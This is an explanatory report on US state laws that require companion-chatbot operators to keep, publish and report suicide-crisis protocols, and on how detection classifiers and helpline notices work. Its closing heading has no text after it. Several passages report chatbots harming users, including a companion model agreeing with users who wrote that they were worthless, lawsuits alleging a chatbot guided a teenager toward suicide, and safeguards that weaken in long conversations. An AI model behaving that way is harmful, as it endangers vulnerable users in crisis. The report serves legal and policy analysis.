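# Crisis protocols for AI chatbots: what operators must publish, how suicidal ideation is measured, and liability when behaviour differs

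## What is a crisis protocol for a chatbot, and why do laws now require one?

A crisis protocol is a chatbot operator's rules for detecting signs that a user may be thinking of suicide or self-harm, and for how the chatbot and the company then respond. These chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. New York and California passed the first laws requiring these protocols in 2025. Nearly a dozen US states now have such laws, according to Hanson's article *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies privacy law. Most of these states also require the operator to publish the protocol or report on how it works in practice.

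### Ideation, self-harm and the legal terms

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, which clinicians divide into grades. In passive ideation, a person wishes to be dead or not to wake up, but has no thought of acting on the wish. In active ideation, the person thinks about killing themselves, and may also have considered a method, worked out a plan, or formed some intent to act. A person may have a detailed plan without intending to use it, or may intend to die without having decided how. Clinicians distinguish these states with interview scales that depend on direct questions, which a chatbot usually has not asked in ordinary conversation.

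Self-harm overlaps with suicidal ideation but is distinct from it. Many people injure themselves with no intent to die, often to relieve distress, which clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury. The chatbot laws generally name both self-harm and suicidal ideation, so one protocol has to cover both.

The grades matter because some are much easier to detect in text than others. Hanson writes that language models do fairly well when a user states an intention outright but are inconsistent with passive or ambiguous statements. A protocol written to cover "suicidal ideation" may therefore catch explicit statements but miss many that are passive or ambiguous.

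In these laws, an operator is the person or company that makes a chatbot available to users, even if someone else built the underlying model. A start-up that sells an AI friend built on a larger firm's language model is an operator and must meet the legal duties itself.

Most of the laws regulate companion chatbots, roughly those able to sustain a human-like relationship, though the exact definition varies. Under California's SB 243, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, a companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, has anthropomorphic features, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. California excludes customer-service bots, stand-alone voice assistants, and video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content. New York's definition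 is slightly narrower because it also refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user's history or to start conversations unprompted.

California's test depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. A general assistant like ChatGPT can hold long, personal conversations, so it may well meet the test. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore expects continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products.

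Most American protocols direct people to 988, the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Anyone in the United States can reach it free of charge, at any hour, by calling or texting 988 or through its website. A notice that points a user to such a service is called a crisis referral. The user still has to contact the service themselves.

### Three linked promises

In a crisis protocol, an operator promises to detect when a user's messages suggest that they may be at risk, to respond with at least a crisis referral, and not to make matters worse. Operators often detect risk with a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of danger and flags anything above a threshold. To avoid making matters worse, the chatbot must not encourage suicide, give information that would help someone attempt it, or discourage the user from seeking help. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says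 ChatGPT's "top priority" is not making "a hard moment worse". An operator cannot respond to a sign it has missed, and in the same post OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and let through content it meant to block. An operator can also keep one promise and break another, for example if its chatbot shows the 988 number at the right moment but agrees twenty messages later that nobody would miss the user.

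### How many people this concerns

One in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share use them for companionship, according to a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that use for emotional support falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those aged 65 and over.

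Other surveys have produced quite different numbers, largely because their questions and samples differ. In November, Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported on a study which found that nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI turn to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Pew's figure is not directly comparable because it also counts people who don't use AI. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) gives the first nationally representative US estimate of how many young people use chatbots for mental health advice, with use most common between 18 and 21. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reported a much lower figure from an English survey, nearly 3% of adolescents. Part of that gap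 probably comes from age, since the American sample includes 18- to 21-year-olds.

In the study that Gawel covered, the share rose to almost half among users in severe psychological distress, and Sandle reported much higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people in England. Operators should therefore probably expect people who bring their troubles to a chatbot to be at risk more often than general population figures suggest.

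It is harder to establish how many of them show signs of suicidal thinking, because the companies hold the conversations. The main figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems, still cites the first figure as the platform estimate.

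A small percentage of a very large user base is a lot of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, from which ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) derived a figure of 1.2 million people a week. With the 900 million users that *AI in Psychotherapy* assumes, the same rate gives about 1.35 million. (That paper's count of messages is less reliable. It puts the flagged messages at 12 million a week, but 0.05% of the 2.4 billion messages it starts from is 1.2 million. That would be less than one message for each flagged user, so the total it starts from is probably too low as well.)

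OpenAI's percentage of users covers only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, and leaves out those who expressed a passive wish to be dead or only hinted. It is also a weekly rate, so the number affected over a year is larger unless the same people come back every week. But the percentage could also include people who had no such plans or intent, because OpenAI's detection system applied the label "potential" planning to conversations, and no clinician assessed the people who wrote them. OpenAI explains that with events this rare, the system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Small changes in method can also move the estimate a good deal, and the company warned that its figures might change materially.

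Independent researchers have shown that the measured share of chatbot conversations about mental health depends heavily on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of conversations, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. The classifier also made errors, since two human reviewers who checked a random sample of 370 conversations found that about a third of those it had flagged did not concern mental health.

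McBain and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports such figures separate crisis conversations from clinical questions and from the much larger number of conversations about feelings and relationships. Crisis protocols are for the first group. Much of the public argument mixes all three, so people can cite both estimates of well under 1% and surveys finding that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion as measures of the same problem.

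None of this shows that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, compared OpenAI's numbers with a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. About 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. A service with hundreds of millions of users would receive messages from suicidal people every day even if it had no effect on anyone's state of mind. The operator has to respond to those people whatever caused their suicidal thoughts, so the case for requiring a protocol does not depend on whether chatbots are a cause.

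### From reported deaths to the first statutes

Legislators responded more to particular deaths than to statistics; both of the first statutes came before OpenAI published its estimate. In 2024 a teenager who had formed an emotional relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters, died by suicide. The family sued the company, as *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* recounts. In 2025 Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide at 16. His parents say a chatbot guided him to the decision, as CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reports, and they sued OpenAI that August. The families' claims about what the chatbots did, and that this contributed to the deaths, are allegations.

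Parents testified before state legislatures and the US Senate. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry. New York passed the first law in 2025, making it unlawful to offer an AI companion without reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. California followed that October with SB 243, the first such law with specific protections for minors.

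Some of the reported deaths are of adults. Sophie Rottenberg was 29, and according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case bears most directly on the promise to notice, because when a person tells nobody else, the operator's system may be the only thing able to detect the signs.

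California's legislature and governor also turned down stronger measures. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits of operators from SB 243 before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He objected that it could amount to a total ban. The Future of Privacy Forum reads these choices as a preference for disclosure and protocols over closer supervision. California left the products on the market and relied on operators to write and publish their own rules and report each year how many crisis referrals they had made. It also gave injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue under the statute themselves.

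Public opinion has since leaned towards caution. In June 2026, 36% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with depression, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Only 17% thought they do more to help, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30, the heaviest users, were more likely than older adults to say chatbots do more to hurt (41%), while 23% said they do more to help.

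Without a required audit, outsiders must rely largely on the published protocol, and they have no agreed standard for judging it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of one proposed safety test, notes that no universal standard exists for deciding whether a chatbot is safe. That leaves three questions for operators, users and courts. What must an operator publish, and in how much detail? What counts as measuring suicidal ideation, when California law requires "evidence-based methods" for it but defines neither term? What are the legal consequences when a chatbot behaves differently from its operator's published protocol?

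## What must an operator maintain, publish and report?

California's SB 243 spells out an operator's duties more fully than New York's earlier law, and later statutes in Oregon, Washington and Hawaii build on it. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a chart of the three West Coast laws. The full text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), is short, and much of its meaning depends on single words.

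### Whom the California law covers

The law applies to every operator that makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, wherever the company is based. It sets no minimum company size, so a two-person start-up has the same duties as OpenAI.

The exceptions are narrow. The business software exception applies to a bot used "only" for customer service, a company's own operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. A shopping assistant that also offers companionship is arguably outside it. A stand-alone voice assistant is exempt only if it doesn't sustain a relationship across several interactions and doesn't produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A smart speaker that runs on a modern language model could fail either condition. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California's capability test may also cover tutoring systems and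 coaching assistants. Washington uses a similar test.

### The protocol and the referral

An operator's main duty is to keep its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". An operator that offers a chatbot without a protocol is therefore in breach even if no user ever mentions suicide.

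The protocol covers what the chatbot produces. The only means of controlling that output that the law names is a crisis referral. The operator must show a notice pointing to a hotline or text line "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". This clause implies a duty to detect such messages, since the referral depends on it, but doesn't state that duty directly. The law also doesn't set how many of the relevant messages the system must catch, or define suicidal ideation. A clinician would count a passive wish not to wake up, but it is unclear whether a court would.

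The word "content" causes the opposite problem because, read literally, it covers any mention of suicide by the chatbot, including a kind question about how long the user has felt this way. California's reporting clause is equally broad, since it calls for protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A chatbot that followed this clause literally would show a hotline number and change the subject. Hawaii's legislators reused the clause a year later but replaced "about" with "promoting", which is probably what California's legislators meant.

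Washington's law requires an operator to maintain and *implement* its protocol, but California's uses only the verb "maintains". An operator in California that wrote a sound protocol and then ignored it could argue that it had still maintained one. The better reading is surely that a document nobody follows is not a protocol for preventing anything, but the text doesn't settle it.

### What goes on the website

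SB 243 requires the operator to "publish details on the protocol" on its website but doesn't specify which details. The operator doesn't have to name its detection method, give an error rate, or explain what happens if a user keeps talking about suicide after seeing the hotline number. Nor does it have to update the page when the product changes, although operators change their models often. Either two paragraphs of reassurance or a forty-page technical document might satisfy the clause.

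The operator must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The statute does not address how detection affects users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in its analysis of SB 243 that an operator may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental-health information to find users at risk, which could conflict with its existing privacy obligations.

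### The annual report

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must state how many crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation, and for restricting the chatbot's own replies on the subject. It may contain only this information, and no personal information about users. The office posts the data online. Because the first report covers the previous calendar year, operators should have been counting referrals since the law took effect.

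The referral count will be hard to interpret. It counts notices, so one person who sees the notice twenty times adds twenty to the total. The operator doesn't have to report its number of users or conversations, and the law is unclear about whether to count only referrals given to Californians. Most importantly, the count doesn't show how many cases the system missed. Suppose two services each report 10,000 referrals, none of them a false alarm. If users of one service sent 11,000 messages that called for a referral and users of the other sent 100,000, the first service caught about 90% of those messages and the second caught 10%.

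The reporting section ends with the sentence "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." This sentence has puzzled lawyers the most. Its placement is odd because none of the items in the annual report is a measurement of suicidal ideation.

### What the drafts contained and lost

An earlier draft of the bill did call for such a measurement. According to a California State Assembly committee's description from July 2025, operators would have had to report how many times they had "detected exhibitions of suicidal ideation by users" and how often a chatbot "brought up suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Independent third parties would have regularly audited each platform, and the operator would have had to publish a high-level summary of the results free of charge.

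The enacted law includes none of this. Instead of the two counts, it requires operators to report the number of referrals and describe their protocols. An operator that had to count detected ideation would have needed a way to measure it, so the "evidence-based" sentence was probably meant to govern that count. Without the count, it is unclear whether the sentence applies to operators' classifiers, their statistics or both.

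The deleted count of detections, reported alongside referrals, would have let anyone see how often a system detected a user at risk without showing a hotline. The deleted count of chatbots raising suicide themselves was the bill's only figure on the product's own behaviour. Neither count would have included cases the system missed, because an operator can only count what it detects. Auditors could have estimated those by testing the system with known examples, so removing the audits was probably the largest loss.

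Other parts of the bill also became narrower that summer. The 3 July 2025 version, summarised in California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), would have required chatbots to disclose their artificial nature to every user before any interaction and again every three hours. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping people engaged. By 4 September, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature, the general disclosure applied only where a reasonable person would be misled, and a further set of duties applied only to users the operator knows to be minors.

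### How the other states differ

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to help, usually as a precondition for offering the chatbot. The laws differ in how good the detection must be and how much of the protocol operators must disclose.

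New York's Article 47 requires the least. Its crisis provision is a single sentence, quoted in full in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The operator's protocol must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to users' suicidal ideation or talk of self-harm, and must refer those users to a crisis service once the system detects it. An operator that makes a reasonable effort and still misses a user has presumably complied. The provision does not require operators to publish the protocol or report on it. The law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

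Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) sets the strictest requirements for detection methods. The protocol must use "evidence-based methods for detecting" input that consists of suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent. This duty is clearer than California's because the evidence standard applies to detection itself. After detecting such input, the chatbot must give the user contact details and a link for 988. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth peer-support line instead.

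The Oregon protocol must also cover users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. The operator must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides them with "additional intervention". The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define "additional intervention", which could mean anything from a more persistent message to a human reviewer. It might also include steps like those in a failed Virginia bill, which would have required operators to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk situations. That requirement raised serious concerns about privacy and users' safety.

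Commentaries disagree about where Oregon's annual report goes. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) has operators reporting to the Oregon Health Authority. That was true of the bill as Oregon Legislative Assembly members first introduced it, but not of the version they passed. The enrolled text requires the operator to post the report on a publicly accessible website by 31 December each year, with the number of referrals from the preceding calendar year and the details of the protocol. Since the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the report due that December would, read literally, cover 2026, when Oregon did not yet require any referrals. The first useful figures may not arrive until 2028. (Tobey and colleagues make a different slip. They name Hawaii's as the only law besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practice, on the strength of its "evidence-based methods", and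 overlook the same words in California's.)

Washington's HB 2225 has a looser detection standard but stricter publication requirements. The protocol must include "reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm ...", as quoted in Gluck's chart. The operator must also take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. It must publish the protocol's details and the previous year's number of crisis referrals on its website and in the app. Anyone can therefore see the referral count in Washington too, and users are most likely to come across it in the app. Gluck still treats Washington as the weaker state on transparency because it has no separate annual report.

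By contrast, Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) moves California's evidence clause out of the reporting section and makes it a direct duty to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm". The trigger is also wider than elsewhere. The protocol must cover user prompts "regarding" suicide or self-harm, so a parent worried about a daughter would trigger it as well as someone at risk. The operator must send an annual report to the state health department but doesn't have to publish anything itself. The department, unlike California's Office of Suicide Prevention, doesn't have to post what it receives. The governor's message to the legislature, *gov.msg.no. 1350* (Green, 2026), records that the law was signed on 14 July 2026, and it has been in force since then.

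Connecticut's SB 5 extends the protocol to violence against others. It became law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address any expression that indicates a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. A bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) also refers to "certain required detection methods", so the standard may be stricter than "reasonable efforts" suggests.

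| Law | What sets off the duty to respond | Standard for detection or measurement | Publication | Report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | "reasonable efforts" | None required | None required | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | User expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Details of the protocol on the website | Yearly to the Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027; the office posts the data | 1 January 2026 |
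| Hawaii, SB 3001 | User's prompt concerns suicidal ideation or self-harm | "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm" | None required | Yearly to the health department from 1 January 2028 | 14 July 2026 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | User expresses suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent; a further duty if the user continues | "evidence-based methods" for detection; "clinical best practices and expertise" for the follow-up | Details of the protocol on the website | Yearly on a public website, with the referral count | 1 January 2027 |
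| Washington, HB 2225 | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | "reasonable methods" | Details of the protocol and the yearly referral count, on the website and in the app | No separate report | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | User's words indicate a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | "reasonable efforts" | None in the legislature's summary | None in the legislature's summary | 1 January 2027 |

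The remaining laws, in Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island, take effect in 2027, with Idaho's and Nebraska's following on 1 July. Colorado and Georgia join Oregon in requiring a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Colorado's attorney general has also proposed rules for judging whether an operator took "reasonable measures" to keep certain outputs from minors. The attorney general would consider how effective the safeguards were and whether the operator tested, monitored and documented them. The proposed rules cover sexual content and emotional dependence, not the crisis protocol, but Tobey and colleagues expect that courts and regulators elsewhere may borrow from them because no other state has offered comparable guidance on its companion chatbot law.

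More state laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed one of them. New York has added a second statute, which covers only minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reported in October, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that the law bars developers from designing chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves and requires providers to check users' ages.

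An operator with users in every state is more likely to write one protocol that meets the strictest wording than a separate protocol for each state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ambiguities in the laws may lead companies to do this. At present, that would mean following Oregon's rules on detection and follow-up and Washington's on publication.

Congress had not passed a comparable law as of 25 October 2026, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey from an app maker. Proposed bills include the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that opponents may challenge the state laws on free-speech grounds or by arguing that federal law pre-empts (overrides) them.

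### Adam's Law and the child crisis protocol

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, along with other child-safety bills (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law keeps SB 243's general protocol and adds a much longer set of duties towards users under 18, most of which begin on 1 July 2027. The final text is available on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking service (*SB 1119*, 2026).

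An operator must either determine each user's age, using signals from app stores and operating systems, or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to children in writing and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or suicidal ideation, or discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. By default, a child's sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours, and the chatbot doesn't draw on past conversations. Only a parent can change those settings.

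For children, the operator needs a "documented crisis response protocol", which must include a timely and clear referral to a crisis service within the product. If the operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things: notify, as soon as practicable, a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless telling the parent would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child "streamlined access" to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline. An operator that notifies a parent must also let the child know that it is doing so.

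So the law doesn't oblige an operator to warn parents of an imminent threat, although some accounts give that impression. Under the final text, a button that calls 988 may well be enough. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" in such cases in his press release on the California State Senate website, but leaves out the 988 alternative. His description is closer to an earlier version of the bill, which in June 2026 still required notice to a linked parent within twelve hours of a substantial risk appearing, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

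If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also preserve any record of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, and keep that record usable for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account in that time.

An operator must also preserve records once it has notified a parent of an imminent threat. The section doesn't seem to require this if the operator responds to the threat by offering the 988 helpline instead, unless it later learns that the child came to harm. This may be a drafting accident, but it gives operators a reason to prefer the helpline, and they might not keep some of the records most useful for checking whether a chatbot's behaviour matches its protocol.

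Adam's Law also requires operators to publish a "child safety policy". It must explain how the operator prevents harm to children, how the chatbot responds when the operator detects harm, and how the crisis protocol works. The operator must keep this policy accurate, which SB 243 doesn't require for the general protocol. But the policy needs only a "high-level description", while SB 243 requires "details". A company could arguably satisfy both laws with a current but vague child safety policy and a more specific but outdated general protocol.

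SB 1119 deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. The bill sets no date for this deletion, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new protections for children start six months later. In between, neither law appears to require those reminders, though operators still have the general duties to maintain and publish a protocol and to refer users to help.

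### Audits from 2029

Adam's Law restores the independent audits that legislators cut from SB 243, but only for children's safety. An operator that allows children to use its chatbot must get an audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later. It must then get another every two years, and sooner if it plans a substantial change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

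The auditor must report whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, and must describe the tests behind the safeguards. This is the first point in California's scheme where someone outside the company compares what it promised with what it does. The operator must give the auditor all reasonably necessary documentation and keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

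SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section because legislators were still considering a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. The shorter version applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the longer one applies if it does not. Newsom has since signed AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The shorter version has no independence rules of its own, presumably because the registry will supply them. It also drops the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official summary of SB 1119 still mentions it.

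The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit report, which the operator must post within 90 days of receiving the report. The attorney general gets a somewhat fuller summary and may obtain the report itself "for cause", but must keep it confidential. Earlier drafts of the bill, collected by CalMatters (2026), would have required more disclosure. Auditors would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual account of the findings from 2028. Legislators removed both provisions. While the bill was in the Assembly, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators eased what the coalition called burdensome compliance obligations, according to a July 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly. A group representing start-ups objected to the cost.

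Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year need no audit before 2032. The largest general assistants will therefore be audited first, while many of the smaller apps that sell only companionship can wait another three years.

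## How does a protocol work inside a product, and what do operators publish about it?

A crisis protocol runs on several separate systems, any of which can fail while the others work. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, sort these systems into three layers: the language model, the product around it, and the company's policies for reviewing and escalating conversations. Suppose a user types that they would rather not wake up tomorrow. This message expresses passive ideation, which a protocol could easily miss.

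### The model and the classifier

The model writes the reply, and its training largely determines the content. Anthropic rewards its chatbot, Claude, during training for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm, according to its post *Protecting well being of users* (December 2025). The company decides what is appropriate partly from people's feedback on Claude's behaviour and partly from its own ideas about Claude's character. Claude also receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation on Claude.ai. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

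A model with this training might ask the user what has happened and mention a helpline, but training only makes a good answer more likely. Companion app company Replika admitted in an undated blog post that its model occasionally agreed with users who wrote that they weren't good enough, because it took the words at face value. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards may degrade over long conversations, as ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors* reported in September 2025.

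The model's replies to users at risk are also hard to count. The operator can store the text, but the system does not record whether the model recognised a risk. To learn how many replies mentioned a helpline, the operator has to search the text or grade a sample, by hand or with a model judge (a language model that scores transcripts against a written rubric).

Many operators therefore run a classifier alongside the model. Anthropic's is a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. Suppose such a classifier gives the message about not waking up a score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.7, nothing happens. At 0.5, the system flags the message, but it also flags more song lyrics, jokes and novels. When OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had underestimated some messages, it said it was tuning its thresholds but didn't say what they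 were.

Smaller companies sometimes describe this step more fully. The companion app flrt ai scans every message for known crisis phrases, and a language model then assesses context and tone, according to flrt ai's *Safety & Crisis Support* (2026). Daydream, another companion app, also checks whether risk is building over a session, and it treats a message as a possible crisis if a check fails or times out, according to Daydream's *Safety* (2026). Without this rule, a technical fault could leave a user without a referral and go unnoticed.

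The result also depends on how much of the conversation the classifier processes. A user who has hinted at suicidal thoughts on three evenings looks quite different from one who has done so once. Saltz and Leibowicz found that all the companies they examined with a public policy on self-harm could at least filter single messages, but that tracking risk across a conversation was an industry-wide problem. OpenAI has said it is researching how to continue its response when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

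The classifier is the easiest part of the system to measure. An operator can log each score with the time, the threshold and the classifier's version, and can count flags and failed checks. It can then calculate how many more messages a lower threshold would have flagged. These logs reduce users' privacy, since each score is an inference about someone's mental health. Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act protects such inferences and heavily restricts their use.

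Operators have settled this conflict in opposite ways. The company flrt ai classifies messages and logs them for safety audits. Catloaf Software, which makes companion apps, keeps only anonymous counts of referrals, according to its *Companion Chatbot Safety & Disclosure Policy* (2025). A data leak would therefore reveal less about Catloaf's users, but the company can't use the counts to check which referrals were mistaken or which users it missed.

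### Changing the reply

Once the system has flagged the message, the operator must decide whether the model should still answer it. flrt ai lets the model answer, but instructs it to respond with empathy, mention crisis resources and drop its fictional character if safety requires it. Replika replaces generated text with carefully chosen responses whenever self-harm comes up, according to its blog post. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would reroute sensitive conversations with young people to a different model, LAist reported.

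Other operators stop or pause the conversation. Daydream's companion doesn't reply at all. The dating service MatchWell blocks its chatbots' replies and shows crisis numbers, according to its *Safety Protocols* (2025). Pi, a general assistant, may pause the chat so that the user takes a break (Inflection AI, *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, 2025).

A chatbot that stops replying can't write anything that makes matters worse, which is an advantage for the operator. Saltz and Leibowicz object that breaking off and showing a helpline number isn't necessarily adequate support by clinical standards, and that abandoning someone in a crisis may itself harm them. They compare it with a "warm handoff", in which a clinician personally connects a patient to further care. The objection seems strongest for a passive message like the one in the example, because a user who gets a full-screen panel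 in response to a tentative remark may well avoid making another.

Hanson notes that the state chatbot laws set no threshold for ending a conversation. One California bill would require operators to pause the chat after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours, according to an April summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). An auditor could check a log for compliance, but someone would first have to decide which expressions are credible.

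Some operators also check the model's replies before the user sees them. Daydream filters every reply and withholds any that the filter can't finish checking. Character.AI announced classifiers for both users' messages and its characters' replies in December 2024, according to Dataconomy's *Character AI makes long delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (2024). The number of replies such a filter blocks would be valuable because it would show how often the model produced something the operator considered unsafe, but none of the annual reports now required by state law has to include it.

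### The notice on the screen

If a detection system flags a message on Claude.ai, a banner appears with local crisis services. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that this system is separate from Claude and produces the banner. ThroughLine, a company with a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. The banner may also link to a short safety plan from Koko, a non-profit, in which users note their warning signs and the people they can turn to.

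ThroughLine also supplies ChatGPT's helplines. ChatGPT's notice may read "Help is available" or "Just checking in", and it can appear in response to what a user types or to web pages they view in OpenAI's browser, Atlas (OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*). Neither company shares conversations with the helplines, so a user who calls has to explain their situation from the beginning.

Operators can count how often a notice appeared and how often people tapped or dismissed it, but they can't tell whether a counsellor picked up. The number of notices also depends on the product's design. After Claude's banner appears, it doesn't return for about two hours, whereas flrt ai's card reappears with each new signal. If a user sends six messages in an hour and both systems flag all of them, Claude shows one notice and flrt ai shows six. The same behaviour could therefore produce a sixfold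 difference in the counts reported under California's rule. It is also unclear whether a helpline number in the chatbot's own reply counts as a referral, or whether a notice that only checks in on the user does. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators to settle on a definition of "referral" and keep an audit trail well before the first reports are due.

### People inside and outside the company

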